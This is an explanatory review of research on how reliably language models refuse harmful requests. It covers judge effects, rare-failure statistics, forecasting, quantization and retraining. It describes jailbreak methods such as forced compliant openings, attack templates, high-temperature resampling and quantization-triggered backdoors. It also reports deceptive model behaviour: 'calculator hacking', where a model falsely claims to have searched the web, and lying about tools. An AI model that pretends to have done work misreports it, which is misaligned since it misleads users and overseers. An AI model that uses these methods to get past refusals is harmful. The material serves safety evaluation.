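Safety researchers also test models with attacks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. They usually report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which the attack produces a harmful reply. *The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026) studied how much this rate varies when the attack stays the same, using four published attacks on five open-weight models with 1 to 70 billion weights.

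The judge again had the largest effect. When Monteuuis and colleagues required ten "harmful" verdicts in a row instead of one, measured success fell by 12 to 24 percentage points. It did not fall when the judge ran at temperature zero, so the drop came from the judge. Raising the judge's temperature from 0 to 1 lowered measured success by 15 to 54 points; the largest drop was from 86% to 32%.

Changing an attack's random seed usually moved its success rate by 20 percentage points or less, and changing the target model's temperature moved it by at most 18. The seed comparison used only ten prompts, so a 20-point difference is two prompts. The attacks kept the same order of success throughout, which suggests that their rankings are more reliable than their success rates.

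Monteuuis and colleagues conclude that a single verdict overstates an attack's success. However, requiring ten harmful verdicts in a row is very strict, because a reply that the judge calls harmful 95% of the time would pass only 60% of the time. The right rule depends on what the tester wants to know. An attack that works on 20% of attempts has about a one in ten million chance of working ten times out of ten, but an 89% chance of working at least once in ten attempts. The second figure matters to an attacker who needs only one harmful answer.

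### Larger models and agents

Larsen warns that the results may not hold for models larger than 12 billion parameters or for closed models. The study also used no system prompt and cut replies off at 512 tokens.

Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, tested seven open-weight models, including the newer Gemma 4 12B and Qwen3.8-27B. For each prompt that a model refused at temperature zero, they sampled ten replies at a temperature of 2.0, which is very high. Between 14.5% and 38.2% of these prompts, depending on the model, got at least one coherent reply that was not a refusal. About half of the test prompts were harmless, so some of these replies may have been appropriate.

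Howard and colleagues also propose a way to keep refusals stable. The engine first generates the opening of a reply at temperature zero. If the opening matches a known form of refusal, the engine finishes and returns that refusal. Otherwise it discards the opening and samples a reply in the normal way. At temperature 2.0, this method preserved 98.3% of the refusals on average, compared with 91.9% without it, and added 2–4% to the typical response time for other requests. The method cannot help with harmful requests that the model already answers at temperature zero.

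Results for frontier models come from much smaller tests. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) asked GPT-5.1 Chat to score a pseudo-scientific claim about human genetic variation. The model refused in six of 20 runs in one round of testing and three of 20 in a later one, a difference that could easily be chance. It gave mixed results even at temperature zero. Claude Opus 4.1 refused in all 15 runs through its web interface but never refused through the API. Because the test used a single prompt, it shows that a frontier model's refusals can vary but gives little evidence of how often they do. Monteuuis and colleagues sent each of 20 harmless prompts ten times to two Claude models at temperature zero. Pairs of replies matched exactly 98.5% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 58.5% for the larger Sonnet 4.6.

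Agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, also vary from run to run. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) repeated each evaluation ten times and found that success rates differed between runs even at temperature zero. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) ran 15 models repeatedly on the same tasks. It measures an agent's consistency on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the probability that the agent completes the task. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, one that succeeds 90% of the time scores 0.64, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. Over two years of model releases, the paper's overall reliability score, which includes consistency, improved much less than accuracy.

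*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) gives a possible reason. It divides errors into bias, which is the same in every run, and variance, which changes between runs. In its synthetic tasks, bias fell sharply as models got larger, but variance fell less. None of these agent studies measured refusals, so they give only indirect evidence that larger models will still change their safety decisions between runs.

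### Rare behaviour across many copies

A popular model runs as many copies on many servers. The copies have the same weights, so they share the same rare behaviours, and a behaviour too rare to appear in a test can occur every day in use. If it occurs with probability p in each conversation, the chance of at least one case in N conversations is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

If p is 1 in 100,000, a test of 10,000 conversations has only a 9.5% chance of finding at least one case. A service with 10 million conversations a day will produce about 100 cases a day.

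A test with no cases still sets an upper limit on p. The chance of seeing no cases in N conversations is (1 − p)ᴺ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% confidence limit of about 3/N, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. After 10,000 conversations without a case, a tester can say with 95% confidence that p is below 3 in 10,000. At 10 million conversations a day, there could still be up to 3,000 cases a day. To support a limit of 1 in 100,000, the tester would need about 300,000 conversations without a case. If the judge misses half of the harmful replies, the limit doubles.

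The rule assumes that the test conversations are a random sample of real ones. Suppose that one prompt in 1,000 gets a harmful reply 1% of the time and the others never do, so the average is again 1 in 100,000. A test with 10,000 different prompts finds a harmful reply 9.5% of the time, as before. A test that repeats 100 prompts 100 times each finds one only about 6% of the time, because it usually includes none of the risky prompts.

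In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) looked for rare harmful replies by drawing 10,000 replies at temperature 1.0 to each of 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests at temperature zero, but gave at least one harmful reply to 74.0% of them in 10,000 draws. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five models, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B in small samples but less safe after 1,000 draws.

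Judge errors matter more at this scale. A judge that wrongly labels one harmless reply in 10,000 as harmful would, on its own, produce at least one "harmful" reply for 63% of requests. Olmo's 17.9% suggests the judge errs less often than that, because even if every case were a mistake, the error rate would be only about 1 in 50,000. Errors at that rate could not explain Llama's 74%, though the judge may make more mistakes on Llama's replies.

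### Forecasts from small samples

Researchers can estimate rare behaviour in several ways without running millions of test conversations. Angell and colleagues use *importance sampling*. They alter a copy of the model to make harmful replies more common, draw replies from this copy, and correct for the change. If a harmful reply is 1,000 times as likely from the altered copy as from the original, it counts as one thousandth of a case. With 500 draws, the method can estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. At that probability, 500 draws from the original model would have only a 5% chance of including a harmful reply. The method requires access to the model's weights.

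The estimates also depend heavily on how the request is worded. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase each request 25 times without trying to trick the target. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, rephrasing raised the estimated chance of a harmful reply from about 1 in 7 million to 1 in 700.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a small set of prompts to predict how likely the riskiest prompt in a much larger set is to produce a harmful reply. They measure the probability p of a harmful reply for each prompt in the small set. For the ten prompts with the highest p, they plot −log(−log p) against the logarithm of how rare such a prompt is. The points fall roughly on a straight line, which they extend to forecast larger sets. When they forecast misuse for 90,000 prompts from 900, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true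 value, compared with 72% across all the test sizes they tried. The method assumes that future prompts resemble the test prompts, and attackers can break this assumption by adapting to the model.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI tested forecasts of model misbehaviour against real use. They took past ChatGPT conversations, removed the last reply and had a new model write a replacement. The rate of misbehaviour in the new replies served as the forecast. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the company now uses the method in its safety reviews before release. The table compares some forecasts for GPT-5.4 with the actual rates per 100,000 replies. The group fixed these forecasts before looking at the results.

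| Behaviour | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Disallowed sexual content | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Disallowed self-harm content | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Disallowed extremist content | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Calculator hacking, in which a model uses the browser tool as a calculator while pretending to have searched the web, was 21 times as common as forecast. To find out why, Williams and colleagues reran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment. The largest errors remained, so the main cause was a difference between the simulation and the live service. They suspect the software that generated the replies. Without such differences, the forecasts would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 at most.

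Even this method can miss the rarest failures. A sample of about 700,000 replies was enough to rule out new kinds of misbehaviour only above a rate of 2.86 per 100,000. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would have a 9.5% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

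## Does compressing the weights change what a model refuses?

Compressing the weights can change what a model refuses. Some 4-bit copies refuse far less often than the original, others refuse more often, and many hardly differ. 8-bit copies rarely differ from the original in their overall refusal rate. Neither the number of bits nor the usual quality checks reliably predict how a particular copy will behave.

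The question matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can make a compressed copy with a single command and publish it without testing its refusals.

### How rounding to 4 bits works

A 4-bit code can stand for only 16 different values. The simplest method splits each weight matrix into small groups, finds the smallest and largest weight in each group, and places 16 evenly spaced levels between them. Suppose the weights in one group run from −0.30 to 0.45. The levels are then 0.75 / 15 = 0.05 apart, and each weight moves to the nearest one:

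| Original weight | Stored code | Weight after rounding | Rounding error |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.30 | 0 | −0.30 | 0 |
| −0.12 | 4 | −0.10 | +0.02 |
| 0.02 | 6 | 0.00 | −0.02 |
| 0.07 | 7 | 0.05 | −0.02 |
| 0.21 | 10 | 0.20 | −0.01 |
| 0.45 | 15 | 0.45 | 0 |

The file stores the codes and, for each group, the lowest level and the spacing. Real groups are larger, often 32 or 64 weights. With 64 weights per group and 16 bits for each of those two numbers, the file uses 4 + 32/64 = 4.5 bits per weight. One unusually large weight makes the whole group less precise. If the largest weight here were 1.20, the levels would be 0.1 apart and the errors about twice as big. At 8 bits there are 256 levels, so the spacing is 17 times finer.

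Engineers call this method round-to-nearest. Other common methods and formats are:

- GPTQ rounds a matrix column by column and adjusts the remaining columns to make up for the error so far.
- AWQ runs sample text through the model to find the channels that matter most, and rescales them so that they lose less in the rounding.
- GGUF is the file format of llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers. Its levels range from Q8_0, with about eight bits per weight, down to Q2_K. The popular Q4_K_M mixes 4-bit and 6-bit matrices and averages about 4.85 bits, according to Banterhearts' *Technical Report 125 v3* (2026).
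- NF4 and MXFP4 are 4-bit formats that space their levels unevenly, with more of them near zero.

An attacker can also prepare a model that behaves well at full precision and misbehaves only once someone quantizes it, but the studies below cover ordinary compression.

### Refusals lost while quality held

Many teams check a compressed model's quality first and test its safety only if the quality has dropped. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) examined this shortcut on 51 pairs of model and format. Kadadekar tested six models of 1.2 to 7.6 billion weights, each at several GGUF levels, and added five 4-bit AWQ builds and six 4-bit GPTQ builds.

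Kadadekar calls a build "hidden-danger" if its quality score falls by no more than 2 points while its refusal rate falls by at least 10. Nine builds met this definition, including seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ builds. The quality column shows the change in BERTScore, which measures how closely a reply resembles a reference text.

| Model | Build | Change in quality (points) | Change in refusals (points) |
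|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral-7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Q3_K_S | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Mistral-7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Q2_K | +2.4 | −12.3 |

None of the six Q4_K_M builds is on the list. Their refusal rates, based on a judge model's labels, differed from the baseline by at most 2.7 percentage points. Q4_K_M uses more bits per weight than AWQ and GPTQ, but the difference is less than one bit, so the compression method seems to matter more than the file size.

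The five largest losses are much better evidence than the other four. Banterhearts' *Technical Report 134 v3* (2026), which appears to describe the same experiments, gives 18.3 points as the smallest change in refusals that the experiments could reliably detect. The losses for the last four builds in the table are smaller than that.

The refusal rates in the table also come from a program that looks for standard phrases, and compressed models often use different wording to refuse. For Phi-2 with GPTQ, the program found refusals in 3.2% of replies, while a judge model found them in 41.9%. For Llama-3.2-1B with GPTQ, the drop in refusal rate shrinks from 68 points to 44 when a judge model labels the replies, but is still very large. Kadadekar also had a second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, relabel 11,470 replies, and every hidden-danger build stayed in its category.

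The gains in quality are doubtful too. Banterhearts attributes the small Llama models' gains to degenerate, repetitive output that happens to score well. The companion report suggests instead that the models score higher because they answer harmful requests at length. That cannot be right if, as Kadadekar describes, the score comes from ordinary tasks such as summarization. If the first explanation is correct, the compressed Llama-3.2-1B was simply damaged, and a better quality test might have caught it. Kadadekar's advice to test refusals directly holds either way.

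Kadadekar also looked for a warning sign that takes less work to check. Models that lost refusals tended to open their remaining refusals in more varied ways. A score based on this change flagged all nine hidden-danger builds and one borderline case, and cleared 23 of the 45 compressed builds. But Kadadekar fitted the score to these same builds, so it may do worse on others.

### Changed labels and an unchanged rate

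A compressed copy can differ in ways other than refusing less on average. Dutta, Krishnan and colleagues showed in *Accuracy Is Not All You Need* (2024) that quantized models change many individual answers while their accuracy stays flat, because the changes roughly cancel out. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), which uses the same measure, credits them with introducing the term "flips" for such changes in compressed language models.

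*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) relates flips, which are changes in the most likely token, to the *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two models' token probabilities. Suppose the original model gives "Sorry" 52% and "Sure" 48%, and the compressed copy gives them 49% and 51%. The distance is 3 percentage points, and the top token flips. If "Sorry" had started with a wider lead, the same distance would not have flipped it. These two kinds of case roughly balance over many positions, and at a temperature of 1, the share of flipped tokens was typically about 1.07 times the distance.

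Refusal labels also flip, so researchers studying compression need to know how many would change anyway. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, estimated this using 8-bit copies of three chat models with 3 to 4 billion weights. The 8-bit copies predict text almost exactly as well as the originals, so they should show how many labels change when nothing important in the model has changed. Kaya wrote down the main tests before collecting the data.

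In the first test, each model received 562 harmful requests, each with the first eight tokens of a compliant reply. This "forced start" brings a model close to the point where it could either continue or refuse. A judge model then labelled each full reply. The temperature was zero throughout, and when Kaya reran two of the unchanged models on 100 prompts, they produced identical text.

| Model | 8-bit replies identical to the original's | Labels changed | Change in harmful rate (points) |
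|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8% | 9.6% | +0.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 35% | 10.1% | −1.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 7% | 3.0% | −1.2 |

All three changes in the refusal rate are small enough to be due to chance. When two tokens were almost equally likely, the slightly altered weights sometimes changed which one the model chose, much as rounding in the serving software does. Some prompts moved from refusal to compliance and about as many moved the other way, so the rate stayed almost the same.

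At 4 bits, about twice as many labels changed. For Llama-3.2-3B, 104 of the 562 labels changed, half in each direction, so the harmful rate stayed the same. For Qwen2.5-3B, 101 labels changed. In 68 of these cases only the 4-bit copy gave a harmful reply, and in the other 33 only the original did, so the harmful rate rose by (68 − 33) / 562, or 6.2 percentage points. If each change were equally likely to go either way, a split this uneven would occur less than once in a thousand tries.

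### Two 4-bit shifts in opposite directions

The forced start raised 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B's rate of harmful replies from 18.0% to 24.2%, as scored by the judge. Kaya also labelled 800 replies by hand and estimated a rise of 19.4 points from them, with a 95% interval from 6 to 33. This estimate is higher mostly because Kaya cut replies off at 128 tokens. Many replies open with something like a refusal and are just starting to comply when they end. Kaya counted these as harmful, while the judge usually counted a reply as harmful only if it contained the harmful content itself. Both methods show a rise, but its size is uncertain.

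The second test was closer to ordinary misuse. Kaya sent 400 jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request, and let the models begin their own replies. The original Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% of them, and the 4-bit copy with 34.8%. The 8-bit copy's rate was only 1.3 points lower than the original's, which could be chance.

The 4-bit Llama also refused 5.7 percentage points more of the harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so it had not become better at recognizing harm. Kaya had not planned this comparison. The model's refusals of plainly worded safe requests hardly changed.

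Each shift appeared in only one of the two tests, so a tester who ran only one would have missed a shift. Qwen2.5-3B did not change significantly on the jailbreak prompts, and Llama's shift disappeared when Kaya began the model's replies with "Sure, here is".

Kaya kept the 400 prompts separate from an earlier set of 200, and the results for Qwen3-4B show why. On the earlier set, the model's 4-bit copy complied 10 points more often than the original. On the 400 new prompts, the difference was 3.8 points, which was not significant after correcting for the number of tests.

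### Tracing the shifts to the rounding error

*Aligned but Fragile* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that any change to billions of weights might weaken a model's refusals. It treats random noise and quantization as similar disturbances that can push a model across a sharp boundary from refusal to compliance. Kaya tested whether the size of the disturbance alone could explain the two shifts, or whether its exact pattern mattered.

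To do this, Kaya subtracted the original weights from the 4-bit weights to get the rounding error of every weight, then built new 16-bit models with altered versions of the error:

- The mirror reverses the sign of every error. In the example above, rounding moved −0.12 to −0.10, so the mirror would use −0.14.
- Three shuffled builds keep the same errors but assign them to different weights in the group.
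- Three builds use random Gaussian noise of the same overall size.
- Two builds use half and twice the real error.

The table shows, in percentage points, how each build changed the rate of harmful or compliant replies in the test where the model had shifted.

| Build | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Actual 4-bit copy | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Same error added to 16-bit weights | +4.8 | −10.7 |
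| Average of six shuffled or random errors | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| Mirror | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Half the error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Twice the error | +10.7 | −17.8 |

The second row confirms that the shifts come from the changed weights, not from the software that runs 4-bit models. Errors of the same size as the real ones but with a different pattern had almost no effect on average, which is evidence against the idea that any error this large weakens refusals. The mirror shifted both models in the opposite direction, although neither shift was statistically significant by itself. The effect grew steadily with the size of the real error.

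Six random builds per model is a small sample, and Llama's ranged from −7.3 to +6.5 points. The three shuffled builds alone averaged about half the real shift. So a random change of this size can also move a model's refusals by several points, but its size doesn't predict the direction.

Kaya did not find another measurement that predicts the shifts either. With half the rounding error, Llama-3.2-3B gave the original model's harmless replies only about 0.5% less probability per token, which a routine check would probably miss. Yet its compliance with jailbreak prompts fell by 5.8 percentage points. The MXFP4 build of Qwen2.5-3B lost more predictive accuracy than any of the model's other working builds but did not shift in the forced-start test.

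Examining the models' internal activations did not help much either. Earlier research had found a single direction in a model's activations that largely controls refusal. The real rounding error moved both models along this direction as expected, but several builds whose behaviour stayed the same also moved along it. Kadadekar also found that the direction barely changed in any of the AWQ and GPTQ builds tested, including those that had lost most of their refusals.

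### Conflicting results for Llama 3.2

Kadadekar found that 4-bit Llama-3.2-3B refuses less than the original, but Kaya found that it complies less. The two studies' set-ups differ in almost every part.

| | Kadadekar | Kaya |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 100 direct harmful requests and 120 jailbreak prompts | 400 jailbreak prompts |
| Labels | Refusal phrases, with judge models as a check | Judge model reading the whole reply |
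| Software for AWQ and GPTQ | AutoAWQ and AutoGPTQ builds, run in Transformers | mlx-lm, on an Apple computer |
| Software for the baseline | Ollama | mlx-lm |
| Round-to-nearest, 4-bit | Not tested | 10.3 points less compliance |
| AWQ | 22.7 points fewer refusals | 1.0 point more compliance, not significant |
| GPTQ | 20.9 points fewer refusals | 5.2 points less compliance |

The prompts probably do not explain the conflict, because Kaya's 4-bit Llama also complied 5 percentage points less often on SORRY-Bench, another set of harmful requests. On the 562 direct requests without a forced start, its compliance fell from 6.4% to 4.4%.

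The labels may explain part of it. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, describe how a detector's mistakes can look like an effect of quantization. If π is the true refusal rate, s the share of refusals that the detector finds and c the share of other replies that it correctly leaves out, then

measured refusal rate = sπ + (1 − c)(1 − π).

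Suppose a model refuses 90% of requests both before and after compression, and the refusal detector never counts any other reply as a refusal. If the detector recognizes 95% of the original model's refusals but only 60% of the compressed model's, because their wording is less familiar, the measured refusal rate falls from 85.5% to 54% even though the actual rate hasn't changed.

Abbas and colleagues compared automatic labels with human ones on eight models with fewer than 2 billion weights. According to an improved phrase detector, 4-bit copies refused 4.7 points less often on average. Correcting the automatic labels with the human ones gave a 3.6-point fall in refusals and a 2.6-point rise in harmful replies. The correction relies on only 100 human-labelled replies and assumes that the labelling tools make the same kinds of mistakes at every precision. Labelling errors of this size are too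 small to explain the difference between Kadadekar's 20-point losses and Kaya's result.

Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ builds ran in Transformers, but the baselines, taken from the GGUF series, ran in Ollama, so the comparison changes both the weights and the engine. Banterhearts acknowledges that the experiments do not separate the two effects. The engine's effect may be large, since Ollama's defaults accounted for most of the 16-point gap that Pape and colleagues measured on a mathematics test. Kaya, by contrast, ran the original models and the main 4-bit copies in the same engine.

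Results from other groups also suggest that the big losses are specific to Kadadekar's builds or to the way they ran:

- *ReQOR* (2026) reports jailbreak success against Llama-3.2-3B of 1.33% for the original, an 8-bit copy and an NF4 copy, and 2% for another 4-bit format. The rates are so low that this test could miss a moderate change.
- In the study by Abbas and colleagues, an NF4 copy of Llama-3.2-1B refused only 0.4 points fewer of 520 harmful requests. Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ builds of the same model lost 62 and 68 points.
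- Kadadekar's own Q4_K_M build of Llama-3.2-1B kept a refusal rate of 90.5%, against 93.6% for the original, according to Banterhearts. Kaya's Q4_K_M builds of Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B did not shift significantly either.

Four-bit compression alone does not make Llama 3.2 stop refusing requests. Particular builds can still differ considerably from the original, and of two builds of the same model with the same number of bits, one can refuse more than the original and the other less. A direct test would run Kadadekar's files and the 16-bit original with the same engine, prompts and judge.

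### How common the losses are

In wider surveys, most 4-bit builds keep their refusals, but a few lose many. Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, tested nine models at three precisions and six temperatures, with about 322,000 replies. For seven of the nine, the 4-bit copy was no easier to attack than the original. The clearest exception was SmolLM3-3B, already the weakest model, whose attack success rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%. All the 4-bit copies used AWQ, so Kadadekar's results do not show that AWQ is unsafe in general.

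Temperature affected the consistency of the replies more than precision did. Prasad and Pal's measure of unstable decisions reached 53.0% at a temperature of 1.0, even when average attack success changed little. Combining high temperature with low precision mostly did no more damage than the sum of their separate effects.

Compression seems more likely to reduce refusals in very small models. Abbas and colleagues found that four of their eight models refused significantly less at 4 bits and none refused significantly more. The largest drop was 18.5 points, in SmolLM2-1.7B. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) may help explain this. It studied reward models, which score replies during training, and found that smaller ones make many more decisions so close to the boundary that quantization can reverse them.

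SmolLM2-1.7B was also an exception at 8 bits, where it refused about 10 percentage points more often than the original. Its 8-bit copy used LLM.int8(), which rounds the intermediate results of the calculation as well as the weights. This makes replies much more sensitive to the other requests in a batch. When Abbas and colleagues shuffled the order of the prompts, 92% of the 16-bit replies stayed the same, compared with 4% of the 8-bit replies. The 8-bit copy refused more often than the original in both orders, so batching does not explain the increase.

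Different kinds of safety test can give different results for the same build. Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026) named their paper *Jagged Robustness* after this unevenness. They tested Qwen3-4B on 300 items from each benchmark and had a judge model label the replies.

| Measure | Original | 8-bit | AWQ | Plain 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive replies on DeceptionBench | 42.7% | 47.0% | 45.3% | 53.7% |
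| Harmful requests fulfilled on SORRY-Bench | 14.7% | 13.3% | 11.0% | 19.0% |
| Instructions followed on InFoBench | 83.3% | 80.3% | 77.7% | 82.3% |

The plain 4-bit copy followed instructions almost as well as the original, but its deception rate was 11 points higher. Agnihotri and colleagues ran each test once and gave no margins of error. The rise on SORRY-Bench amounts to 13 requests and could be due to chance, though Kaya measured a similar rise of 3.8 points on the same benchmark with a 4-bit copy of a later Qwen3-4B. The deception result is harder to attribute to chance, since it involves 33 items.

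After plain 4-bit rounding, the smaller Qwen3-1.7B fulfilled 77.6% of harmful requests, up from 56.7%. But Agnihotri and colleagues classed 42% of its replies as incoherent because they were so repetitive, compared with 3% before rounding. In one example, the model responded to a request for an insult by repeating that it was not insinuating anything. The judge may have counted some of this broken text as compliance, which would exaggerate the loss of safety. The rounded model still scored normally on multiple-choice questions about truthfulness, because that test scores fixed answers and doesn't require the model to write anything.

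### Compression methods that retrain the model

Some methods train the model further while compressing it, and the extra training can do more harm than the rounding. *Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied three such methods to Llama-2-7B-Chat, training with either ten ordinary conversations or ten harmful requests paired with harmful answers. In the original model, 0.3% of harmful requests succeeded. The table gives the share that succeeded after compression.

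| Method | Ordinary data, 4-bit | Ordinary data, 8-bit | Harmful data, 4-bit | Harmful data, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQLM | 18.5% | 17.1% | 77.4% | 75.3% |
| LLM-QAT | 16.9% | 15.1% | 71.2% | 65.4% |
| QLoRA | 42.3% | 41.7% | 85.3% | 83.2% |

The training itself is more likely than rounding to be the main cause, even when the data are harmless. If rounding were the main cause, the 8-bit models should be much safer than the 4-bit ones, but they are nearly as unsafe.

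Chen and colleagues tested AWQ, which involves no retraining, at a high temperature. Attack success rose from 29.8% for the original model to 42.4% at 4 bits and 39.1% at 8 bits. The 8-bit loss is unusual, since Kaya and Kadadekar found no large losses in their 8-bit builds.

Q-resafe also introduces a repair method of the same name. The original model helps produce example replies, and further training teaches the compressed model to prefer the safe ones. The training changes only the weights that matter most for safety, to preserve the model's other abilities. Chen and colleagues report that this restores safety to about the original model's level.

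### Longer reasoning and compressed caches

Compression can also make a reasoning model write more. In *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026), rounding a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model to 3 bits with AWQ doubled its average chain of thought on a set of programming problems, from 19,100 to 38,800 tokens, and cut its accuracy from 17.5% to 4.5%. A 14-billion-weight version lost only 4 points of accuracy on average, and its reasoning grew much less. *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (2026) describes the extra tokens as an easily missed drawback of low-bit models.

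Longer reasoning cancels some of the savings from compression and gives rounding noise more chances to change the result. Neither study measured refusals.

A host can leave the weights unchanged and still compress the *KV cache*, which holds intermediate results for the earlier tokens of a conversation so that the engine need not compute them again. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou stored this cache with fewer bits in eleven models with 3.8 to 72 billion weights. Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals, although perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, worsened by only 3%. The number of bits at which refusals collapsed varied between model families, and no setting was safe for all of them. Checking that a host had loaded the original weights would not reveal this change.

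## Would the same training, run again, give a model with the same weaknesses?

A second training run with the same data and method would probably give a model with similar average scores but partly different weaknesses. The best evidence comes from small models, because the experiment requires training each one from scratch several times.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process *underspecified* if it can produce many different models that score equally well on the usual test. Chance then decides which one the developer gets, and the models may behave differently on anything the test leaves out. The group trained 100 versions of BERT, an early language model, to rate how similar two sentences are. The versions agreed with human ratings almost equally well, with correlations of 0.87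 to 0.90. But the correlation between their gender associations and the real share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, found a similar pattern in 25 training runs of a smaller BERT. Accuracy on a pronoun test stayed close to 62.6%, while a measure of gender bias ranged from 0.1 to 0.7. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, compared ten runs at each of five model sizes, up to 410 million weights. Average accuracy was stable in all but two of the 50 runs, but pairs of runs agreed only moderately on individual answers, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5.

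None of these models had learned to refuse harmful requests. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with models that had learned to do so.

### An experiment with 150 models

A chat model usually learns to predict text in pretraining, then to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests in post-training. Chang and colleagues started from DataDecide, a public collection with three pretraining runs on each of 25 data sets. The three runs differ only in their training seed. Each model has 1 billion weights. The group gave all 75 models the same post-training twice, with the examples in a different order each time, which produced 150 models.

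Each model answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times, giving about 9.6 million replies across all models. A judge model labelled each reply as a refusal or not, which gave every model a non-refusal rate for each prompt. The correlation between two models' rates shows whether the same prompts tend to jailbreak both models.

Twenty replies give only a rough estimate of each rate. A prompt that a model answers half the time will usually get between 6 and 14 answers in 20 tries, so even two identical models would not correlate perfectly. Chang and colleagues remove this noise with a standard correction:

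corrected correlation = r / √(ρₐ ρ_b)

Here r is the measured correlation, and ρₐ and ρ_b are the reliabilities of the two models' lists. Each reliability comes from correlating the rates from a model's odd-numbered replies with the rates from its even-numbered ones. If these halves correlate at h, the reliability of all 20 replies is 2h / (1 + h). With h = 0.90 for both models, each reliability is 0.947, and a measured correlation of 0.80 becomes 0.80 / 0.947 = 0.845.

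Models post-trained separately from the same pretraining run, which Chang and colleagues call "MZ twins" (monozygotic, or identical, twins), had an average corrected correlation of 0.984. Models from two pretraining runs on the same data correlated at 0.811, and models trained on different data at 0.779. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one list that the other accounts for, which is 97% for twins, 66% for separate runs and 61% for different data. Repeating the pretraining therefore makes a large difference to which prompts break a model, and also changing the data adds only slightly to that difference. The three kinds of pair ranked in the same order for all 25 data sets.

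Even models trained on different data have much in common, because nearly all of them refuse the plainest harmful requests and fail against the strongest jailbreaks. Chang and colleagues used 1,212 prompts, each of which puts one of 300 harmful requests into one of 91 *attack templates*, or reusable jailbreak texts. To remove what the models have in common, they subtracted the average strength of each template and the average difficulty of each request. The gap between twins and separate runs then grew from 0.210 to 0.525. Templates that are strong against one run are mostly strong against another, but which template works with which request differs much more between runs.

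The judge is the weakest part of the experiment. It missed many refusals, and an audit of its labels lowered the average non-refusal rate from 52.8% to 27.8%. Twins often write nearly identical replies, so a judge that makes the same mistakes on both would make them look too similar. To check this, two of the researchers labelled 1,200 replies from four models by hand. The gap was 0.156 with their labels and 0.203 with the judge's labels on the same replies. The 95% interval for the gap with human labels is 0.036 to 0.294, so the gap is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

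### Which prompts break a model, and how often it breaks

A correlation does not reflect the overall level of the rates. If one model complies with every prompt half as often as another, their rates still correlate perfectly. Chang and colleagues therefore analysed each model's average non-refusal rate separately and divided its variance among three causes.

| Cause | Share of the variance in how often models break | 95% interval |
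|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | 49% | 12–70% |
| Pretraining run | 32% | 16–59% |
| Post-training seed | 19% | 11–37% |

The data set had only a small effect on which prompts break a model, but here it accounts for the largest share of the variance. The intervals overlap so much that the pretraining run could matter as much as the data. The two random causes together account for about half of the variance.

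This makes it risky to compare data sets by training one model on each. Chang and colleagues ranked every pair of data sets by the average rate of the six models trained on each. Comparing just one model from each gave the opposite order 23.4% of the time, where chance would give 50%. One model's rate typically lies 3.44 percentage points from its data set's average, and the data sets themselves differ by about as much, with a standard deviation of 3.5 points. Averaging three pretraining runs per data set reduces the typical error to 1.99 points.

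### A rerun from the same seed

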